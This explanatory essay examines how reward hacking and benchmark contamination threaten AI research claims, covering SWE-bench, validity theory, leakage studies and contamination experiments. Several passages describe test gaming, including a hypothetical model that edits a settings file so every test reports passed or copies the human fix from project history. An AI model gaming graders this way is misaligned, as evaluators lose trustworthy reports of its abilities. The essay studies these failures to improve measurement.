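# Reward hacking and benchmark contamination as threats to the validity of AI research claims

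## From a test score to a research claim

Reward hacking and benchmark contamination are two ways in which an AI system can earn a higher test score than its abilities warrant. A system reward-hacks when it scores well on a measure without doing what the measure's designers wanted to reward. For instance, a coding system might tamper with the tests that check its code. Contamination occurs when the test items, their answers or close equivalents are in the data from which the system learned. Both are problems for science as well as engineering, because most claims in AI research rest on scores. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 107 surveys of evaluation practice and described the usual routine, in which researchers train a model, run it on data it has not seen, and compare the result with earlier work. They mostly do this on a benchmark, which is a fixed set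 of tasks with a scoring rule.

### Splitting the data

As a standard precaution, researchers divide their data into three sets. They fit the model to a training set by adjusting its weights, the millions or billions of internal numbers that determine its output. They use a validation set to choose among versions, for example to decide how long to train. They keep the test set out of both steps and use it only to measure the result. The test set is meant to detect failures such as a program that memorises every handwritten digit in its training set but can't read new ones.

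Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write down what the measurement estimates. For a model f and n test items, each with an input x and a correct answer y, the measured error is the average

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where ℓ is the metric, the rule that scores a single answer (say 0 if right, 1 if wrong). The researcher wants to know R(f), the average error over everything the same source of data could produce. R̂ stands in for R on three conditions. The test items must be independent of the model, so nobody may train on them; they must be independent draws from one distribution; and there must be enough of them. Leakage, meaning any flow of information from the test data into the building or selection of a model, breaks the condition of independence.

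According to statistical theory, researchers should keep test sets locked away. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* recounts how they instead put test sets online and competed on them for years. The resulting rankings held up better than the theory would suggest. Image-recognition models ranked in largely the same order on other datasets as on ImageNet, the leading benchmark of the 2010s, although their absolute accuracies did not carry over. The essay is less optimistic about language models, because the people testing them neither know nor control what the models were trained on.

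### What goes into a language model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the stages of model training. In pretraining, developers train the model for weeks or months on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Post-training then refines the model. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from further chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own outputs, and the training procedure rewards good ones and penalises bad ones. The reward may come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of correctness. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specifications.

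Each of these steps can distort a later score. A web crawl may include a benchmark. Reinforcement learning against an automatic check strengthens any behavior that passes, including tricks, and NIST, the US standards agency, warns evaluators that a model may have had the chance to learn such tricks before they test it. When developers alternate between tuning and testing, earlier test scores influence later choices, which the division into three sets was supposed to prevent.

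### A bug, a hidden test and a gold patch

Django, a popular toolkit for building websites, once had a small bug in its username check. Robert Grosse reported in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames* that the check accepted names ending in a line break. The programmers had used a dollar sign to mark the end of the name, but in Python's pattern language the dollar sign also allows a trailing line break. The fix replaced the dollar sign with another end marker, `\Z`, in two lines of code.

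That repair is now a task in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. To build it, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) in 12 open-source Python projects. They kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's test files. The changes to the test files became the hidden tests, and the rest of each pull request, the original human fix, became the gold patch. They then ran the tests before and after applying the gold patch and discarded any task in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

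A model is given the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests, and has to write a patch. Some of the tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. For the username bug, such a test would submit a name ending in a line break and pass only if Django rejects it. Other tests already pass on the old code and must still pass, which guards against patches that break something else. A task counts as resolved if every test passes, whether or not the patch resembles the human one. The metric is the percentage of tasks resolved.

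In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of SWE-bench tasks. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that leading models score above 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024 after experts reviewed 1,699 of the originals. OpenAI has since stopped using that subset too, for reasons given in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), and went on to audit SWE-bench Pro, the replacement it had recommended.

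To take such a test, a model needs a harness, the software that gives it tasks and tools and records its score. *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes one in detail. This harness supplies a short prompt, a command line and two editing tools, limits how much text the model may process, and blocks network access. It also deletes the part of the project's history that postdates the issue, which contains the human fix. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they do not run reliably on its machines. In February 2026 it overhauled the tools, environments and limits and retested key models. Their scores rose significantly although the models had not changed, so a SWE-bench score reflects both the model and the harness.

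### Five premises

Suppose a team trains a coding model with a new method, X. The model resolves 300 of 500 tasks, or 60%. The same model without X, which serves as the baseline (the thing to beat), resolves 260, or 52%. The team writes that X improves the ability to repair software. To get from the two numbers to that sentence, it needs five premises:

1. The system had not met the answers before the test.
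2. The difference exceeds what chance, or picking the best of many tries, would produce.
3. The metric tracks the ability that the claim names.
4. X caused the gain, and the comparison with the baseline was fair.
5. The system earned its score by doing the task.

Freiesleben and Zezulka give the general form of such an argument as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that the measurements M on a set of models F, together with assumptions A, imply the inference I. In the argument for the coding claim, the five premises are the assumptions A.

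Premise 1 is harder to establish than it looks, because every gold patch in SWE-bench was public before the benchmark existed. Jimenez and colleagues checked for contamination by comparing scores on tasks from before and after 2023, and found little difference for most models. Claude 2, when told which files to edit, resolved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones. This was reassuring about the models of the time, though scores this low left little room for a gap to show. Both versions of the team's model share the same pretraining, so memorised answers should cancel out when the two are compared, but only if X does not affect recall. A method that makes a model better at retrieving what it has memorised will raise its score without making it better at repairing code.

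Premise 2 depends partly on the size of the test and the number of attempts. A difference of eight points is 40 tasks on a test of 500 but only four on a test of 50, and four results can easily change on a second run. If the team trained twenty versions with X and reported the best, it is comparing the best of twenty with an ordinary run of the baseline.

For premise 3, the gap is between a concrete set of problems and an abstract ability. SWE-bench covers bug reports and feature requests in 12 Python projects, but "repairing software" includes much more. A test's construct validity is the degree to which its scores reflect the ability it is said to measure. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, argues that few if any have passed a check of construct validity. It borrows such a check from the social sciences, which requires that scores on tests of the same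 ability agree with one another and diverge from scores on tests of something else.

Unfair baselines (premise 4) are a well-documented problem. Liao and colleagues report that in the recommender-system studies they reviewed, a well-tuned older technique, matrix factorisation, outperformed all the newer methods. In deep metric learning, where a network learns to place similar items close together, researchers reran competing methods with the same network design and tuning budget. The differences shrank to almost nothing, and most of the apparent progress had come from better networks and more tuning. The coding team would make the same mistake if it ran X in a new harness but copied the baseline's 52% from a publication that used an old one.

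Premise 5 concerns what the model does during the test. A model with a command line can make the tests pass without repairing the code.

The team has less to defend if it claims less. "X raised the share of these 500 tasks that our harness counted as resolved" is a modest claim and does not need premise 3. Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend limiting the claim to what the evidence for its assumptions supports. Papers in the field seldom stop at the modest claim, which would be of little interest on its own.

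### The older kinds of validity

Social scientists worked on the same problem long before language models existed. Donald Campbell separated internal from external validity in 1957, and in 1979 he and Thomas Cook extended the scheme to four kinds. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity*, give the version now in general use. Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether, and how strongly, the presumed cause and the outcome vary together (premise 2). Internal validity concerns whether that link is causal (premise 4). Construct validity concerns the step from the particular things measured to the general concepts in the claim (premise 3). External validity concerns whether the effect would hold for other people, settings, treatments and measures. None of the five premises fully secures external validity, so the team needs more evidence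 to claim that X will help with a bank's private Java code.

Premises 1 and 5 don't fit neatly into this scheme. Freiesleben and Zezulka, like Liao and colleagues, classify training on test data as a threat to internal validity, while NIST classifies loopholes in a test as a threat to external validity. Both could equally be called failures of construct validity, since the score then measures recall or the exploitation of loopholes. The classification matters less than the evidence each premise requires, because even a randomised comparison with flawless statistics can miss both problems. To defend premise 1, a researcher has to know about the training data. To defend premise 5, somebody has to read the transcript, which is the full record of the model's inputs, outputs and actions.

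*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) cautions that a measure that is valid in one condition of a comparison may not measure the same thing in another. For example, SWE-bench might measure the baseline model's ability to repair code, but measure its ability to pass tests after training with X.

Shadish and colleagues insist that validity is a property of inferences, never of methods or tests. Their example is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst concluded that Hans was responding to subtle cues from his questioners. The taps were therefore good evidence that Hans could read people but poor evidence that he could do arithmetic.

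### Four ways to get a wrong number

Four invented cases, all set on the same 500 coding tasks, separate faults that people often run together.

A laboratory's web crawl collects Django's public code, which already includes the username fix. Months later, a test includes the same bug, and the model writes `\Z` from memory. This is contamination, even though nobody intended it and the model did nothing odd during the test.

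A second laboratory has kept every answer out of its training data. Its engineers try 200 wordings of the prompt, score each on the 500 tasks and keep the best. The score rises by three points, but the gain disappears on 500 new tasks. This is adaptive overfitting, which comes from repeatedly using one test set's scores to decide what to do next. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) looked for this in over a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle, where entrants could check a public ranking as often as they liked, but a separate test set, used only once, decided the winner. Liao and colleagues surveyed this and similar work and found little or no overfitting even after a decade of reuse, though they noted that the studies mostly concerned classification.

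In the third case, a model cannot find the bug, so it edits a settings file, which makes the test program report every test as passed. This is grader gaming, the kind of reward hacking that exploits the scoring program. If the model had instead copied the human fix from the project's history, that would also be reward hacking, but through run-time contamination, because it would have obtained the answer during the test. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) separates the two with a single test. A manoeuvre that gives the system new information about the correct answer is run-time contamination, and one that only changes how the scorer treats a finished answer is grader gaming. For measurement, it doesn't matter whether the model broke an explicit rule. NIST uses the evaluator's intent as the standard, because a solution the evaluator did not intend leaves the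 score measuring something else.

Finally, a model repairs nine bugs correctly, but the harness records nine failures because it blocks a network connection that the tests need. This is measurement error without contamination or reward hacking, and in this case it makes the model look worse than it is.

These cases need different remedies. Testing on new tasks would expose the memorised fix and the lucky prompt, but it would not help with the blocked network or the settings file, which works as well on new tasks as on old ones.

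### When a bad argument has a true conclusion

If one of the five premises is false, the team's argument fails, but its conclusion may still be true. Angulo and colleagues picture two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by working through every question and the other with prior access to the answer key. The second student's score is not evidence of ability, but that student might have scored 92% without the key. Another exam would help settle the question. Likewise, showing that a model has memorised the gold patch for the username bug does not show that it can't fix such bugs unaided.

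Scores can also be too low. Anthropic describes a test in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 had to handle a flight booking under an airline's policy. The model found and used a loophole in the policy. This counted as a failure, although Anthropic judged that the customer got a better solution than the expected one.

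## How test answers get into training data

Premise 1, that the system had not been exposed to the answers before the test, can fail within a single experiment, even if no data is crawled from the web. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, studied research that uses machine learning to support claims in other sciences, such as medicine or political science. They found 22 reviews, from 17 fields, in which specialists had checked their own field's literature for errors. Together the reviews identified 294 flawed papers, and all 22 reported leakage.

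### Leakage inside an experiment

The most basic error on their list is scoring the model on its own training data, with no separate test set. Most of the others are easier to make. Suppose a dataset on civil war contains ten outbreaks among thousands of peaceful years, and the researcher makes nine extra copies of each outbreak so that the model has enough to learn from. The researcher then sends a random fifth of the rows to the test set. For any outbreak row in the test set, the chance that its nine duplicates are all there too is about 0.2⁹, or one in two million, so in practice the model has trained on nearly every outbreak in its test. The researcher can avoid this by splitting the data before copying the outbreaks.

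Filling in missing values can leak test information into training if the software uses every row, including the test rows. Choosing variables by how well they predict the outcome across the whole dataset can also cause a leak, because the test rows then help decide which variables go into the model.

Sometimes an input variable reveals the answer. One study predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether the patient took drugs for high blood pressure. Another study trained and tested its model on tissue images from the same patients, although its claim concerned new patients. Kapoor and Narayanan also count biased sampling as leakage, as when a study of autism left out the borderline cases, which are the hardest to diagnose. Such sampling inflates the score, but no test information reaches the model, so it falls outside the definition used here.

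To see how such errors affect a field's conclusions, the two authors reanalysed work on predicting civil war. They found 12 papers that used a separate test set and published their full code and data. Four of the 12 claimed that complex machine-learning models clearly beat logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Those four were the only papers with errors. One had filled in missing values in the training and test data together, two had wrongly reused a dataset whose missing values had been filled in, and one had used variables that stood in for the outcome. After correction, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the fourth, their lead shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 in AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen case of war above a randomly chosen case of peace.

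The leakage also affected the logistic regressions, but it favoured the complex models because they fit accidental patterns more easily. The coding team with method X therefore cannot assume that leaked answers affect both sides of its comparison equally.

Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a running list kept by its two authors, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. One review in law found errors in 156 of 171 papers, and one in software engineering found them in 11 of 58. The papers are not a random sample, so these figures cannot give an overall rate. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* suggests the total is a vast underestimate and medical fields dominate the list because they check their work most.

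### Four routes into a training corpus

A political scientist can split the data correctly and rerun the analysis, but outsiders usually cannot inspect the trillions of words that language models learn from. Test answers can appear in that text in several forms, which Angulo and colleagues classify by the remedy each one defeats. Apart from run-time contamination, in which a system finds answers during the test, they distinguish four kinds of leaked information: the test item itself, the source it was written from, the event that later settled it, and the general pattern it belongs to.

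In the first route, which Angulo and colleagues call direct, a web crawl picks up a public benchmark, including its questions and labels. Keeping the benchmark private prevents this, as does removing every copy from the training data, though removal is difficult. Paraphrased and translated items also count as direct, because keeping the benchmark private would have prevented them too, but filters that look for matching strings of words miss them. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which training a fairly small model on rephrased test items raised its score on the test to GPT-4's level.

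Derivative contamination occurs when a model is trained on the sources a benchmark was built from, even if the benchmark itself never leaks. For example, a private test in clinical genomics might draw its questions from published case reports. Because the reports are on the web, a model can recall the link between a gene and a disease without having seen the question. Keeping the questions private doesn't prevent this. The test's developers would have to track which sources were in the model's training data, or write questions that require combining several sources.

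Temporal contamination can go unnoticed even when sources are carefully checked. For example, a question might ask the model to predict which gene causes a disease from evidence available in 2015. The 2015 sources may not reveal the answer, but if researchers found the gene in 2019 and the model's training data run to 2024, the model can recall the discovery instead of predicting it. Questions avoid this problem only if they were still unanswered when the training data ended.

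Finally, a test item can be new, private and about a recent event, and still follow a template that appears thousands of times in the model's training data. Angulo and colleagues call this overlap distributional contamination. Some models that do well on newly written word problems fail when testers rename the people, change the numbers or add an irrelevant clause. Angulo and colleagues' remedy is to make such changes and report the scores from before and after.

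A leak can be both derivative and temporal, as the username bug in Django shows. It is derivative because the SWE-bench task was built from the human fix, and temporal because that fix came later, in response to the bug report.

Angulo and colleagues conclude from this scheme that a private test set blocks only the direct route. The conclusion is sound, but it follows almost entirely from the definitions, which make the other routes the ones that do not pass through the benchmark. The scheme does not measure how many points each route adds to a score, so researchers have had to contaminate models on purpose to find out.

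### Copies of a mathematics test

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on web text mixed with copies of the MATH test, which consists of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. They trained a separate model for each combination of model size, from 34 million to 344 million parameters (weights), and number of copies, from none to 3,162. They trained each model on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter.

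Up to ten copies of the test in the training data made little difference to the score, but at around 100 copies it jumped to near its maximum. The team then changed either the wording of the problems or the numbers in them. In both cases, accuracy fell to almost zero, about the same as for the uncontaminated models. The models had learned to recite solutions without learning any usable mathematics.

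The test is about 1.4 million tokens long, so 100 copies make up a large share of the training text, at 2% for the largest model and about a fifth for the smallest. A commercial model trained on trillions of tokens would need far more copies to reach such a share. But it would also have more capacity to memorise, and some real ability that might combine with what it had memorised. The experiment cannot show the net effect of these differences.

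The study also measured cross-entropy, a loss that is low when a model predicts the text of the correct solution well. For each number of copies R, the team fitted the curve

L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) · C^(−α(R))

where C is the computing power used in training and E is the loss that would remain if C were unlimited. Without copies, E was 3.594. With 316 copies, it was 0.0347. Even a single copy took almost every model below 3.594, so that, if the fitted curve holds at any scale, one copy of the test is worth more than an infinite amount of clean training. The comparison is less alarming than it sounds. It extrapolates from very small models, and a single copy lowered the loss without raising the score. A model can carry a measurable trace of a test and gain nothing from it.

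Scores lag behind the loss because a model has to write out a whole solution, and one wrong token can derail it. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the loss at the t-th token of a solution usually follows e + a·t^(−b), with constants that depend on the model and the dose. Adding this up over T tokens gives the chance of reciting the whole solution:

P(T) ≈ exp[−e(T − 1) − a(T^(1−b) − 1)/(1 − b)]

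If e is 0.01, the first term alone limits the chance of reciting 400 tokens to about 2%. If e is close to zero and b is greater than 1, the model's certainty grows faster than errors accumulate, and it can recite solutions of any length. Randomness in the choice of tokens disrupts this kind of recitation. Raising the sampling temperature, which controls that randomness, from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models and cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40.

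### A leaked fact

When researchers cannot control which questions leak, comparing leaked with unleaked questions can be misleading because the leaked ones may also be easier or more familiar. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) avoids this problem by using invented tasks with answers that nobody could work out. Each task presents an arbitrary key, four candidate values, and a database query or small Python program with a missing value. A private list matches each key to a candidate, and a program runs the completed code to check the result.

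For each model and type of task, Singh trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a fixed model. One adapter was trained on the list entries for half of the tasks and the other on the entries for the rest. Every task therefore has a score with exposure and one without, which keeps the task's difficulty from affecting the comparison. The experiment covered 2,048 tasks and two models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B.

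| Model | Type of task | Unexposed | Exposed | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Database queries | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 |
| Mistral 7B | Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Database queries | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 |

Without exposure, the models scored at chance on the four-option questions, as expected. Rewording the task left the gains almost unchanged, at 3.2 to 10.3 points. When Singh changed the names and structure of the database or program, gains of 2.8 to 5.6 points remained.

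These results differ from the collapse on reworded MATH problems because the two experiments leaked different things. Rewording a problem disrupts the recitation of a long solution but not the recall of a short association between a key and a value. When a model has read the case report behind a genomics question, the leak is closer to a short association. Rewriting every question may therefore leave a benchmark of short factual answers compromised.

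The effect sizes are harder to generalize to other models. Singh repeated each leaked record 32 times and applied the adapters at reduced strength, and either choice could have changed them. The results also come from one training run per adapter. Singh does not suggest that others subtract these effects from contaminated scores as a correction.

### The same problem in other words

Large training corpora contain many texts that pose or solve the same problem as a test item but word it differently. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call this soft contamination in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. One item in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list. The team found a function in Olmo 3's training data that does the same thing with different variable names and a different method.

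Olmo's developers publish its training data, so the team could search it for duplicates of test items. The search covered 1% of the pretraining text and all of the post-training data, about 260 gigabytes in total. The team converted every text into an embedding, a list of numbers that puts texts with similar meanings close together, and retrieved the nearest texts for each test item. A language model then classified which of them were real duplicates. By this count, every MBPP exercise had at least one duplicate in meaning, and so did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site.

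Those percentages depend on a broad definition of a match. A training text counts if it states the same task, states a more general task, or supplies the insight that the test problem needs. This includes textbook exercises, such as flattening a list, that most programmers have already seen. An item counted if just one of up to 500 candidate texts matched, so even rare false positives could inflate the percentages. The team therefore had a stronger model recheck the matches. The percentages could also be too low, because the team searched only a sample of the pretraining data and their first judge missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which the training text covered only part of the problem or a more general one. They regard their figures as lower bounds.

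Standard filters remove few of these duplicates. Developers usually remove training texts that share a string with a test item, such as 13 consecutive words. The team applied several developers' published filters to the confirmed duplicates, and no single method removed more than 6.5%. All the methods combined removed 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones. Filters can also miss the exact copies they are meant to catch. The team found exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in Olmo's data for reinforcement learning. Olmo's developers have since fixed this.

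Small datasets can be checked more thoroughly. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meaning. That is about five million pairs, which a computer can screen easily. Checking a pretraining corpus the same way would involve many orders of magnitude more pairs.

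To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark's items, along with reasoning written by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested it on both halves. MuSR, in the first row of the table below, consists of long stories that require several steps of reasoning. For ZebraLogic, the table gives the results for simple paraphrases.

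| Benchmark | Before | Exact copies: seen half | Exact copies: unseen half | Duplicates in meaning: seen half | Duplicates in meaning: unseen half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 85.8% | 86.2% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 39.2% | 36.2% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.1% | 53.6% |

On MuSR the model gained about 20 points on stories it had never seen, whether it had trained on exact copies of other stories or on new versions of them, so it had evidently learned something about MuSR in general. Training on texts that had similar embeddings but were not duplicates had almost no effect. The team calls a gain shallow generalisation if it extends to the rest of the benchmark but not to a related one. For MuSR the related benchmark was a set of detective puzzles, where the model stayed at 28%. Guessing gives 24%, so the puzzles may have been too hard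 to show any improvement. For MBPP the related benchmark was HumanEval, another set of Python exercises. The model's score there rose from 55% to 67% after training on semantic duplicates, which looks more like learning to program. On ZebraLogic, paraphrases hardly changed the score, and a combination of heavier alterations lowered it by more than eight points.

A further experiment tried to use a realistic rate of duplicates. Of the 0.1% of training texts closest to an MBPP item, 40% were duplicates, or 4 in every 10,000 training texts (0.4 × 0.001). To match that rate, the team took 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples and replaced 500 with duplicates of 125 MuSR stories, four for each story. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen stories than they did after clean training. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the clean model got worse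 during the later passes. The rate is realistic only for items as common as MBPP's basic Python exercises, and the team found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the Olmo data it searched.

### Forgetting, and its limits

In most of these experiments the models had little time to forget what they had learned. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) varied both this time and how often the questions were repeated. They trained small models on web text containing questions from seven benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, and held out 10,000 other questions for comparison. Each model got about 20 tokens per parameter, the amount recommended by the 2022 "Chinchilla" study of efficient training. The accuracies were as follows.

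| Parameters | Never seen | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Four copies of these multiple-choice benchmarks raised scores by 6 to 16 points, whereas ten copies of MATH had added almost nothing. The test format probably explains much of the difference. On a multiple-choice question, a model only has to assign the right option a slightly higher probability than the wrong ones, so weak memorization is enough.

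Models can also forget leaked questions as they continue training on other text. The team trained a model of 124 million parameters and measured its training in Chinchillas, where one Chinchilla is 20 tokens of text per parameter. The model saw the leaked questions during the second Chinchilla and only clean text after that. After one more Chinchilla, it still did better on leaked questions, however many times it had seen them. After five, the advantage had vanished, even for questions it had seen 144 times. In a larger test, the team inserted four copies of each of four benchmarks halfway through the training of OLMo-7B, which raised accuracy by 17 points on average. Continuing for 13% of the remaining training time removed 87% of that gain.

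Part of the mechanism is weight decay, a common training rule that shrinks every weight a little at each step. An update made at step t₁ keeps, by step t₂, only the fraction

w = (1 − γλ) × (1 − γλ) × … , with one factor for each step in between,

of its direct contribution to the weights. Here γ is the learning rate, or step size, which may change from step to step, and λ is the strength of the decay. With γ at 0.0003 and λ at 0.1, about 5% is left after 100,000 steps. In the team's experiments, models forgot even faster than this formula implies. Using the formula as a rough guide, the team estimates that Llama 3 405B has forgotten the first tenth of its training data and OLMo-7B the first 40%. The estimate is heuristic, because early data also influence later updates.

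Many current models train for well over five Chinchillas. OLMo-7B trained for 17.5 and Llama 3 70B for more than ten. Bordt and colleagues conclude that a few copies of a benchmark in such a corpus may not matter, and Schaeffer and colleagues also found that additional fresh text reduced the effect of contamination on MATH. But forgetting was incomplete when Bordt's team replaced the fresh text with repeated passes over the same 100 million tokens. Questions scattered evenly through training also had a larger effect than questions bunched at the start or even at the end, and copies on the web are likely to be scattered. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment and again found forgetting, but the effect of 144 copies was still detectable after five Chinchillas. Forgetting also doesn't help with leaks in post-training, such as the ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo's data, because little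 or no training follows.

Leaked test answers can still affect a model after its scores return to normal. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, continued the pretraining of four models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, on 25 billion tokens. For one version of each model, the first 2 billion tokens included five copies each of MBPP and GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The contaminated models' scores rose sharply, then fell to about the same level as the clean models' by the end of the pretraining. After both versions went through the same clean post-training, the gap reopened. It exceeded two points in all but one of the comparisons on GSM8K and MBPP, and reached four for the smallest model.

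Post-training with supervised fine-tuning widened the gap only on the leaked tests, while reinforcement learning also widened it, by less, on clean tests of the same abilities. Reinforcement learning may have turned some of the leaked material into skill. Kocyigit and Yildirim suspect that the leaked items simply served as good training data, in exactly the format of the later test. All of these gaps are small, and the reported error margins leave out variation between training runs, so the recurrence of the pattern across models is stronger evidence than any single gap.

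Fine-tuning affected Schaeffer's MATH models differently. It improved test loss for models that had seen fewer than ten copies and worsened it for those that had seen more, apparently by overwriting solutions they could already reproduce. A drop in test score after fine-tuning can therefore indicate that the earlier score was inflated. Together, the studies give developers a reason to compare contaminated and clean versions of a model after post-training as well as after pretraining, when the effect of contamination may not yet be visible.

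### Practising the type of task

A developer who removes every test item, source and duplicate from the training data, but then adds thousands of multiple-choice questions because the leading benchmarks use that format, will still raise the model's scores. *Task Contamination* (2023) indicates how few examples may be enough. Vicuna and Alpaca are both fine-tuned versions of the model LLaMA. Vicuna's fine-tuning data contained 33 examples of a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and Vicuna improved on LLaMA by 10.6% on that task. Alpaca's data contained none, and it improved by 3.1%. The two datasets differ in many other ways, so this is only suggestive.

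Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied the practice on a larger scale in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They do not consider it misconduct. Developers have good reasons to include instructions and questions in pretraining, to rewrite web text as questions and answers, or to choose a data mixture based on benchmark results. It becomes a problem when somebody compares two models that have had different amounts of this training.

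They tested 56 models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. To separate the effect of a model's date from that of its size and training, they fitted

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where A is accuracy, C is the computing power used in pretraining, c is the point at which scores rise above chance, and r is the chance score. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal computing power. It came to 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. On the face of it, developers had become much better at pretraining.

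Next, the team fine-tuned all 56 models on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage fell to half a point on each test, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The older models had improved a lot and the newer ones only a little, as one would expect if the newer ones had already trained on similar material.

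Two further experiments support this reading. When the team gave practice to only some of the older models, those models led the rest by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, similar to the newer models' lead. The gap vanished once every model had the same practice. In the other experiment, newer models had no advantage on ARC and HellaSwag, which score a model by the probability it assigns to each possible answer as a continuation of the text, but they had a large advantage when the team presented the same questions as multiple choice with all the options listed. Memorised answers would have helped in both formats, so familiarity with multiple choice is the better explanation.

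Practice also matters for claims about emergence, in which an ability seems to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size. As the team gave models more practice, the sudden jumps gradually turned into steady improvement that began at much smaller sizes. Some small models may have done poorly more because they weren't used to answering in the required format than because they lacked the knowledge.

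The proposal is to train all models alike before comparing them. The coding team would fine-tune both of its models, with and without method X, on the same set of repair tasks and then test them again. If the eight-point lead disappeared, X had mostly supplied practice. The extra practice did not drown out real differences between models here, since scores still rose closely with computing power after the adjustment. The adjusted score is the relevant one for a claim about a better training method. For choosing a product, the unadjusted score may be the right one, because people use a model as its developer releases it, and a model that has already practised is more useful to them.

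Outsiders can't make this adjustment for every commercial model, because it requires access to the weights or a fine-tuning service. It also doesn't remove test items a model has already seen. Kocyigit and Yildirim's dormant gaps reappeared after this kind of training, so equal practice could widen a contaminated model's lead on a leaked test while removing the lead that came from practice.

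## Detecting contamination in a trained model

The researchers who planted test answers in training data knew what their models were trained on. Someone who evaluates a finished model usually doesn't, so they have to search the training data, if the developer publishes it, or look for signs of contamination in the model's behavior. Any such method can flag a clean model (a false positive) or miss a contaminated one.

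### Searching the training data

An auditor who has the training data can search them for the test items, usually with the same 13-word matching that developers use as a filter. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) describes such a search through samples of four open corpora for 303,139 items from 12 benchmarks. For nine of the benchmarks, fewer than 0.3% of the items matched in any sample. The researchers tested whether leaked items explained the success of their method for selecting training text. In one comparison, they dropped the 163 overlapping items and rescored, and the method's lead over random selection rose from 2.05 to 2.10 points, so word-for-word copies had not produced the gain.

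Spiesberger and colleagues found that this kind of search misses most duplicates that share a test item's meaning but not its wording. It also produces false positives. SQuAD, a reading test, takes its passages from Wikipedia, so the search can flag SQuAD items in any corpus that includes Wikipedia, even if the corpus lacks the questions and answers.

When the training corpus is secret, some auditors search the web instead. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, looked up 513 MMLU questions and flagged the 13.8% whose wording and correct answer both appeared in the results. They then hid either a wrong answer option or one word of each question and had six models fill the gap. This second method flagged 72.5% of the questions on average. The two figures are too far apart to be estimates of the same thing. The higher one is more doubtful because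 Reddy M and Karmakar compare the models' success with the 0.002% chance of drawing the missing word at random from a vocabulary, but a good reader can often work out a missing word from the rest of the sentence. The lower figure is also uncertain because a question's presence on the web doesn't show that a developer trained on that page.

### Judging by probabilities

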